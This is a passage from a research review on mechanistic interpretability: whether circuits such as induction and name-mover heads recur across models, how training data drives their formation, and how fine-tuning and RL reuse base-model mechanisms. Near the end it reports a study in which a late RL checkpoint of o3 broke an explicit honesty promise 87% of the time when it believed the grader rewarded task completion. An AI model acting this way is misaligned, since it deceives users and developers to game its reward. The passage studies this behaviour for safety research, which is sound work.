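*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that each of its three models had pairs of IOI variants, differing in syntax or the number of people, for which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. Xu used a single sentence template with the names in either order. If the main group of heads depends on the template, three models could rank their heads differently on one template and agree on another.

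### Can the training data be ruled out?

Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as sharing their training data, a filtered web corpus called DCLM. The two models depend on different attention heads for IOI. If they did learn from the same text, the text alone can't explain this difference, and architecture or chance must play a part.

OLMo 1B and OLMoE were in fact trained on different data. AI2, which built OLMo 1B, reports in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) that the model was trained on Dolma 1.7. About 95% of OLMoE's data comes from DCLM, according to Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues in *OLMoE* (2024). The remaining 5% includes some parts of Dolma, and both corpora draw on web pages, so the data are loosely similar. But Muennighoff and colleagues state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in its architecture, training dataset and several training settings.

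The comparison therefore neither establishes nor rules out the data as the cause. The random seed could also be the cause, as Xu acknowledges, because there is only one training run of each model. The specific heads that perform a function vary between seeds, and nobody knows whether the most important type of head does too. If a second Pythia 1B trained with a different seed depended mainly on S-inhibition heads, the IOI table would provide very little evidence about the effects of corpora or architectures.

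### Similar inputs, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared whole layers instead of heads in 14 chat models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models (CKA) was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it, and similarity dropped by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

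Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but compute the answer differently. If so, auditors could expect findings about early layers to carry over to other models, but not findings about late reasoning.

The paper's own baseline weakens the first half of that conclusion. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, so the high similarity in the early part could come largely from the transformer architecture rather than learning. The second half is also questionable, because the paper elsewhere gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. That is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures average over very different layers. A probe for correctness also doesn't necessarily show where a model makes its decision.

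They also tested whether the information that models share affects the models' behavior. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another model's with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found very little shared information. Deleting the directions that such probes use changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. This doesn't show that shared features are mostly unused, because deleting a weak signal should have a small effect whether or not models use the strong ones.

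Models' representations were more alike on mathematics problems that most models solved (CKA 0.89) than on those that most failed (0.76), which fits the argument that demanding tasks have fewer solutions. In the other subjects, the pattern was reversed or almost absent. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic and many ways to reason about everyday situations, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

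### Separating the task from the model

Programming languages let researchers compare many concepts at once because their grammar provides a list of them. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, studied 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports, in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each concept, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt containing it, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the response is specific to the concept.

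Roughly the same concepts had the largest shares in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the most concept-specific layers were around 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. These layers were at about the same depth for both languages in each model, so the difference depends on the model rather than the prompts. It is also much larger than the differences in depth between Pythia and Mamba.

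In both models, the concept-specific share was two to three times larger for Rust than for Python. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its keywords less ambiguous. Keyword ambiguity could also explain part of the agreement between the models. If "for" is ambiguous in Python, both models will respond to it in other contexts, and its concept-specific share will be small in both, even if their mechanisms differ.

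Finding neurons dedicated to the same concepts in both models also doesn't show that the models share circuits. Wilam tested the neurons by ablation only in Qwen and only on Python. Of the seven concepts reported in detail, four passed clearly, two were marginal and one failed. Nobody has yet shown that the corresponding neurons in DeepSeek affect its output. Wilam says that comparing two models can't establish whether the corpus, the architecture or the seed caused the difference in processing depth.

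### What the public models can't separate

That last limitation applies to nearly all of this work. Researchers mostly compare models that someone else has released, and these tend to differ in several ways at once.

| Models | Training data | Architecture | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled | Different | Same | Different |
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | Same | Different | Same |
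| Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B | Different | Different | Different |
| Qwen and DeepSeek code models | Different | Different | Different |

This confound weakens the negative results more than the positive ones. If two models share a circuit despite having different data, tokenizers and seeds, none of those differences was enough to prevent it from forming, but if they don't share one, any of the differences could be responsible. Only the comparison of Pythia with Mamba both held the data fixed and measured the effect of changing the seed, and in that comparison the architecture made little difference to the features.

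On this evidence, a new language model will probably contain recognisable versions of parts such as induction heads and name movers, because copying helps predict text in any large corpus. We can be much less confident that the model will depend most on the same part, or that the relevant layer will be at the same depth. A developer who disabled S-inhibition heads in OLMoE because they mattered most in OLMo would have had almost no effect on OLMoE's top answers. Refusal mechanisms may recur even less reliably, because refusal depends much more on post-training.

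A better experiment would train each of two architectures on each of two corpora, with one tokenizer and at least three seeds per combination. Those 12 or more training runs would be affordable for models of 160 million parameters but expensive for models of a billion. Xu proposes part of this design, training a mixture-of-experts model on the Pile. If that model still depended mainly on previous-token heads, the architecture would become a much more likely explanation for OLMoE's results than the corpus.

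## How do the statistics of the training data decide which circuits form?

Researchers isolate the effect of training data by training small models from scratch on deliberately varied data. Most of these experiments study induction heads, which continue repeated text, because they are easy to measure and form early enough to keep training runs short. The data clearly matters, but many changes to it only affect when the heads form. A capability that usually appears alongside a circuit can still develop when training weakens that circuit.

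### Memorising or looking back

Large language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody trains them specifically to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether this in-context learning comes from the statistics of the training data.

They trained transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels, which they call in-weights learning. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy its label from there. They measured in-context learning by testing the models on new characters with arbitrary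 labels, and in-weights learning by testing them on familiar characters that had no match in the sequence.

Increasing the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects. Neither change alone was enough for in-context learning.

No model kept both the ability to memorise characters and the ability to use context for new ones when every character was equally common. A model kept both when the frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, as words in English roughly do, where the second most common character appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. It memorised the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters didn't learn from context on the same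 data, so the architecture matters too.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why rare items have this effect. In its toy task, a model predicts the second token of a pair, either from memory or by finding the same pair earlier in the context. Memorising is easier, so the model does it first. It then makes few errors on common pairs, so those pairs stop contributing to the gradient that would build an induction head.

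Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries where the memorised answer happens to be wrong. Once the model has memorised the usual answers, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to approximately

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

times its original size. If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the head receives about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. Burstiness works in the opposite direction. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long context instead of once, the gradient roughly triples. The proofs assume an idealised transformer without MLPs, so they explain the direction of Chan and colleagues' results better than they predict exact numbers for a language model.

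### When induction heads form

Language models have no separate labels to copy, but their training text repeats itself constantly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). For each model, they recorded the point at which the best head's prefix-matching score began its steep rise. They added six Pythia models, for a total of 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens $N$ at that point:

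$$N = T \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives

$$574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens}.$$

Pythia models use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the prediction is

$$574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

With the larger batches, induction heads form after about 18 times as many tokens but only roughly 390 updates, instead of 2,800. Two models trained on the same 100 million tokens could therefore differ in whether they have induction heads simply because their batch sizes were different.

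Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this correlation is inflated because both counts are the number of updates multiplied by the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

The formula has no term for model size, and adding one didn't improve the fit. This agrees with Trott's finding that previous-token heads form at nearly the same step in Pythia models of different sizes, since those models share a batch size and context size. The formula also has no term for the training text. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to models trained on two ordinary, mostly English corpora, so it describes how the training set-up shifts the timing for text like that.

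### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Aoyama and colleagues selected 64-token passages and varied how many contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made induction heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they started to form. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E is again followed by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

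They generated artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics and trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations of the two properties. A fitted curve puts the boundary for forming induction heads at

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The next token has to match about 16% of the time if 90% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of the time if 10% are, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

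Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition in whether induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads form. With the two values swapped, the share is still 9%, but no induction heads form, because copying the token that followed last time gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

In a further experiment with fully synthetic data, repetition alone was not enough to produce heads with a high prefix-matching score. None formed when each token was drawn independently of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures detected some partial copying. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when token frequencies were Zipfian and the tokens fell into categories whose members have similar neighbours,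 as nouns and verbs do. This is a second case in which a skewed distribution like that of natural language favours learning from context.

### Which training samples build the head?

These experiments change the whole dataset. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead trace a head back to individual samples. They score each training sample $z$ by

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

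where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample, $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the token it should copy, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. They calculate all of this only for the head's own parameters. A high score predicts that training more on the sample will strengthen the head.

The score is only an approximation, so the researchers checked it by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. During the period in which the induction head forms, they removed the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total (100,000 of about a million in the smallest model). The head then formed later or more weakly, while removing the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Repeating the high-scoring samples made the head form sooner. After either change, the models eventually reached similar scores.

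Many of the influential samples look like poor training data. They include XML files, LaTeX code, database rows and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". They all contain repetition, but repeated pairs don't fully account for their influence. Chen, Luo and Pan also inserted otherwise random text with the same repeated pairs and triples, and it helped the head less than the high-scoring samples did.

The influential samples are spread evenly over the period studied, so the sudden rise in the head's score doesn't come from a burst of helpful text. In the smallest model, the score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in that period. Copying is useful on so much ordinary text that no small set of documents is necessary.

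The effects also carry over between heads and between models. Samples selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others. Synthetic text based on patterns from the 14-million-parameter model raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four model sizes. But at 160 million parameters, some heads lost their induction role while others gained it, much as Tigges and colleagues saw with name-mover heads.

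These experiments also suggest a limit to the timing formula. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, the steep rise began at about step 1,200, three times as late as the formula predicts for Pythia's batch and context sizes. Aoyama and colleagues did not include models that small when they fitted the formula, so model size may affect the timing in very small models.

### Delay and prevention

An auditor can expect to find the usual circuit in a fully trained model if a change in the training data only delays the circuit, but not if the change prevents it from forming.

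| Change to training | Effect on induction heads | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Form after fewer updates but more tokens | Timing |
| Removing influential samples while the heads form | Form later, then reach similar scores | Timing |
| Fewer passages with repeated pairs | Weaker, and absent at 30% | Strength, then formation |
| Infrequent or unreliable repetition | Absent after training on artificial text | Formation, or a delay longer than the run |
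| Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer | Absent after a billion tokens | Formation, or a delay longer than the run |

The last column is partly a judgement, because a head that is missing when training stops might have formed later. Musat and colleagues' result shows why a delayed head and one that would never form can look the same in a short training run. As long as some of the data requires looking back at earlier context, the gradient for the induction head is smaller but not zero, which should delay the head. The gradient vanishes only when the model can answer every query from memory.

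Chen, Luo and Pan's removal experiment has the opposite weakness. It removed influential samples only while the head was forming, so later training data could still contain plenty of similar text. The models' recovery therefore doesn't show that they would have formed the same heads without such text throughout training.

Some evidence suggests that permanently changing how much weight tokens get in training can prevent a language model from forming an induction circuit. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Wang and Murfet, who gave some tokens more weight than others. Depending on the weighting, induction in a 3-million-parameter model formed earlier, later or not at all.

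### Training with less copying

A change of data that weakens a circuit may or may not remove the capability that researchers attribute to it. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at the same time as models became better at using their context, and proposed that the heads account for much of in-context learning. Because the two appear together in ordinary training, researchers can't tell whether the heads produce the ability by observing more models trained that way.

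Şahin and colleagues separated them by not rewarding the model for copying. When a pair such as "D" and "urs" appears for a second time in a passage, their method leaves the text unchanged but excludes the prediction of "urs" from the loss. This changes the training objective, not the data, but it has much the same effect as removing the incentive to copy that repetition provides. The method affected 31.7% of the tokens in the Pile, the training corpus.

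They trained billion-parameter models both this way and the ordinary way, then tested them on 34 tasks that require more than copying. For example, after a few pairs of countries and capitals, the model has to complete "Egypt" with "Cairo".

| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
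| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

For a control model, the researchers ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, and the model still repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens they ignored, not how many.

The last two rows differ because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can succeed by copying it. When the researchers excluded such examples, the ordinary model did worse than the one trained without a reward for copying. Part of that gap may come from the ordinary model copying wrong answers, so the gap doesn't prove that the other model learned the tasks better. But the other model could still complete new examples. It developed this ability at about the same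 time as the ordinary model, without the sudden rise in prefix matching that marks ordinary training.

The results rule out the claim that a model must suddenly form many induction heads before it can learn such tasks in context. They don't show that in-context learning needs no induction heads at all, because one strong prefix-matching head remained and the model could still copy to some extent. Şahin and colleagues found that function vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, still developed and remained important for the tasks. The main comparison rests on one run of each kind, though two more seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

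The finding seems to conflict with Chen, Luo and Pan, who report that in-context learning improved when they strengthened induction heads and worsened when they weakened them. The disagreement comes largely from how in-context learning was measured. Chen, Luo and Pan calculated how much lower the model's loss is late in a passage than near its beginning. A model that copies well scores high on this measure because there is more earlier text to copy late in a passage. Şahin and colleagues calculated a similar score using only tokens that copying can't predict. On that score, the sudden improvement during ordinary training disappeared, and the model trained without a reward for copying did at least as well as the ordinary one. Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment is therefore good evidence that induction heads improve prediction of repeated text, but weak evidence about other kinds of in-context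 learning.

### Training with more copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse. They inserted short snippets into the Pile, each with 20 random tokens followed by a copy of them. One variant reversed the copy, and another mixed both types of snippet. Snippets were most common at the start of training and gradually disappeared. Models of the same size received the same number of updates and the same compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

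Training on the snippets didn't reliably improve performance. On standard benchmarks, the billion-parameter models averaged 24.3% with the best type of snippet and 24.2% without any. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. At all three sizes, the models trained only on natural text also predicted held-out text better.

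Sabry and Belz's abstract describes the increase in induction activity as reliable, but their detailed results are more mixed. At 130 and 500 million parameters, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural data had 12 heads with a positive induction score, while the model trained on forward copies had 6. The reversed snippets produced almost no heads that copy backwards. So adding data that would reward a circuit doesn't guarantee that the circuit forms.

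Sabry and Belz tested how much the models depended on their induction heads by removing the strongest ones in each layer and repeating the simple tasks. The billion-parameter models' scores changed as follows.

| Training data | Strongest induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −12.9% | +0.7% |
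| With a mixture | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The natural-only model depended most on these heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that early training on copying leaves a model with several redundant copying heads, so removing the strongest ones does less harm. That is plausible, but the measurements are noisy. In the smallest natural-only model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%.

The two studies are consistent if a model tends to rely on whatever mechanisms its training built. Removing induction heads from a trained model hurts performance because the rest of the network developed alongside them. Training a model with weaker induction heads does less harm because other parts can develop in their place. An ablation therefore shows what one trained model depends on, but not what a model with different training would need for the same capability. This makes it hard to predict a new model's abilities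 from the absence of a familiar circuit.

### Three places for the same circuit

Training data that strongly favours an induction circuit may not determine which layers it forms in. Musat and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three circuits solve the task, and the initial weights determine which one forms.

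They varied the initial strength of two connections between heads, one linking layers 1 and 2 and the other linking layers 2 and 3. Which circuit won often changed abruptly at a particular strength, and the circuit with the strongest initial connection didn't always win. For example, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only if the connection between layers 2 and 3 was also strong, even though that connection isn't part of it.

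Musat and colleagues explain this as competition between circuits. The circuits in layers 1–2 and 1–3 use the first head in the same way, so they can support each other. The circuit in layers 2–3 competes with both because it needs the second and third heads for different jobs. If the 2–3 circuit starts strong, it can hold back the 1–3 circuit long enough for the 1–2 circuit to win.

Şahin and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind in a language model. They took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which included information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that responded most strongly were among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. The random initial weights apparently made some heads better suited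 to prefix matching than others.

This helps explain why retraining with a new seed moves a function to different heads while the algorithm stays the same. The data determines how useful it is to look back and copy, and the initial weights influence which heads do it.

### Frequent facts and linear representations

Safety tools rely more on directions than on circuits that copy, and how often a concept appears in the training data may affect whether a linear tool can read it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They call a relation linear if a single linear map takes the model's representation of each country to that of its capital.

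In OLMo-7B, such a linear map consistently existed for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together at least about 1,000 times in pretraining. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It didn't matter when in training they appeared together, and some rarer relations were linear too. The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues counted facts in existing corpora and didn't retrain the models with different counts. Frequent relations may also be simpler or appear in more varied contexts.

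If frequency is the cause, filtering a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data could both reduce what a model knows about it and change how the model represents any facts it still knows. A linear probe trained on an unfiltered model might then fail to detect those facts, even after being rotated to fit the filtered model. Nobody has tested this for a safety-relevant concept.

None of these experiments changed the data behind a safety behaviour, and the largest retrained model had 2.8 billion parameters. Copying is also an unusually favourable case for convergence, since nearly a third of the tokens in the Pile complete a pair that has already appeared in the passage. Refusal depends mostly on a much smaller set of post-training examples. Removing a tenth of them could have a more lasting effect than a similar cut had on induction heads, because too few similar examples may remain for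 the model to form the same mechanism later.

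## Does a new training objective build new mechanisms or reuse old ones?

In the induction-head experiments, researchers varied the training of models that started from random weights, whereas post-training starts from a model that already has induction heads, features and other learned parts. The two main forms of post-training are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the model's own answers more likely if a grader scores them highly. If both forms mostly adjust existing parts, findings about a base model (one with pretraining only) should largely hold for the chat and reasoning models built from it.

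### Old heads and added heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. The model reads a list that begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, and has to complete "Box F contains the". In the base model LLaMA-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works in four steps:

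1. Heads at the first mention of "F" collect information about that part of the list.
2. Heads at the second mention of "F" fetch this information.
3. Heads at the last token pick it up from there.
4. Other heads at the last token use it to attend to "apple", which becomes the answer.

The heads mainly pass along the correct item's position in the list, not the box's letter or the object's name.

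Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the output of each of the other heads with that head's average output. They left the MLPs intact.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, training only small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
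| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, training all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size got almost nothing right, so the circuit clearly survived. Prakash and colleagues report that it recovered 89% and 88% of the two arithmetic models' performance. Those percentages make the result look slightly better than it is, because a circuit that hadn't improved at all would already have recovered 80%. The old heads alone account for six or seven of the 16 points that arithmetic training added, so fine-tuning did strengthen the old circuit. It also added to it. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

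Moving activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into LLaMA-7B also made it better at the task. This works only if the models represent the relevant information along nearly the same directions. Transferring activations between separately trained models usually requires learning a conversion first, but a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and may not end up far from them.

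### A direction with a new effect

A model can also keep a representation but use it differently. Reasoning models often backtrack, writing something like "Wait" partway through a problem and then trying another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

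They ran the same reasoning texts through both models. In each, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, and subtracted the average over the whole text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as readily as adding its own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

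The base model therefore already had the representation, and the reasoning training gave it a new effect. An auditor who tested this direction by steering the base model would have correctly concluded that it was unrelated to backtracking in that model, but the conclusion would have been wrong for the reasoning-trained model.

The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active across much of the text, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise also caused some backtracking, though less than adding the direction did. The result comes from a single model trained by imitation, so it is unclear whether RL produced backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 in the same way.

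### Do the base model's features still fit?

An SAE trained on a base model gives a broader test because it covers thousands of directions at once. If it also reconstructs the chat model's activations, most of those directions have not changed. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports that the SAEs transferred for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B.

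An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss the differences that matter most for safety. Suppose post-training creates a feature that is active on one token in 10,000. An SAE without that feature would reconstruct the other 9,999 tokens as well as before, so its average error would barely change. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) and other studies that follow training with one fixed SAE face a similar limit. The SAE can detect changes in the features it already has, but it has no latent for a new one.

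Crosscoders address this by learning one dictionary for two models together. Each feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ but two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, which give its direction in each model. If the base vector has a length close to zero, the feature counts as chat-only. The original method keeps features sparse by adding a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

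This penalty can make features look chat-only when they aren't. If both models represent the same concept, the crosscoder can use one shared feature, with a penalty of $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$, or two features that are active together, one for each model, with a penalty of $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, and the concept may show up as one chat-only feature and one base-only feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction. The penalty can also shrink a short base vector to zero, so that a feature the base model represents weakly appears to be absent.

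The paper's remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors. A split pair then takes up two places instead of the one a shared feature needs, so training favours sharing. The original crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, many of them wrongly. BatchTopK labelled far fewer, but more of its 3,176 most chat-specific features passed the tests for being truly specific to the chat model than the original's did. Some of these features concern refusal and false information.

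Chat training does seem to create some new features, though far fewer than the early comparisons suggested. Crosscoders also cannot detect the kind of change that Ward and colleagues found. A crosscoder would classify the backtracking direction as shared because it is present in both models, even though it affects only one model's behaviour.

### Imitation and reinforcement compared

Several results suggest that RL disturbs a model less than SFT does. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum summary of research on RL with automatically checkable rewards, reports that this training leaves about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for SFT. It also reports that a rank-one update to each weight matrix can work about as well as changing all the weights. Such an update replaces $W$ with $W + uv^\top$, so that

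$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + u\,(v^\top h).$$

The layer does everything it did before, and also adds $u$ to its output in proportion to how far the activation $h$ lies along $v$. If $v$ is a direction the model already uses, this directly gives an old representation a new effect. That would also fit the finding in *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) that RL amplifies behaviours the model learned in pretraining. But a small change to the weights can make a large difference to behaviour.

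Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared how SFT and RL affect a model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with RL, and searched each version for the attention heads that matter for answering chemistry questions. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit contained about 52% of them and the RL model's about 68%.

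These circuits are so large that much of the overlap would occur by chance. The SFT circuit includes 46% of the model's 576 heads, so a random set of that size would contain about 46% of the original circuit. A random set the size of the RL circuit would contain about 51%.

| Version | Share of the original circuit found | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
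| After SFT and then RL | 68% | 51% | 17 points |

The RL model still stays closer to the original circuit, but taken literally, the table implies that SFT replaced nearly the whole circuit. That is hard to reconcile with the entity tracking results, where 72 heads survived almost intact. A noisy search is a more likely explanation. The RL run started from the SFT model, yet its circuit is closer to the original than the SFT model's is. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL can restore disrupted parts of a circuit, but a search that returns somewhat different heads each time could produce the same pattern. Repeating the search on the starting model would help to separate the two explanations.

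The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting, which the researchers set out to explain. They analyzed circuits for chemistry questions, the kind of task they were training, rather than for the abilities that SFT damaged. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares two further steps of post-training, not a base model with its successors.

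### One picture, two networks

The way training searches for a solution can affect a network's internals even when the final behaviour is the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) gives a visual example using small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so running one on every pixel draws a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site produced mutated versions of them, over many generations. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks to draw the same pictures using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method for neural networks.

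The Picbreeder and SGD networks draw the same skull. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth and leave the rest of the picture alone, while similar changes in the SGD network distort the picture in ways that don't correspond to its parts.

Rotating the internal coordinates could in principle create this impression, just as it can stop a probe from working. To rule that out, Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights of the two butterfly networks along random directions. The difference remained in this test, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

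These networks are tiny, and the two searches differ in almost every way. Picbreeder users weren't aiming for a skull when they started. SFT and RL both use gradient descent and usually start from the same pretrained weights, so they probably differ much less. Still, the case shows that the route training takes can change a network's internal organisation.

### Which answers the model prefers

Circuits for tracking boxes or answering chemistry questions implement abilities, but safety audits often examine dispositions that pretraining does not settle, such as whether a model will keep a promise when breaking it would earn a higher score.

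*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, using checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without safety training. This is normally hard to measure because a model that follows its developer's wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the developer and grader agree.

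They therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
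|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Tests on coding style count against the possible objection that the late checkpoint simply absorbed the documents better. Over the run, the model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when other authorities, such as users and the leadership, disagreed with each other.

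The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but RL evidently doesn't always make a model favour its grader.

There are two reasons to expect RL to spread dispositions that nobody intended to reward. One is correlation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each answer a score $s$ for some trait and write $\omega$ for the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

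$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s],$$

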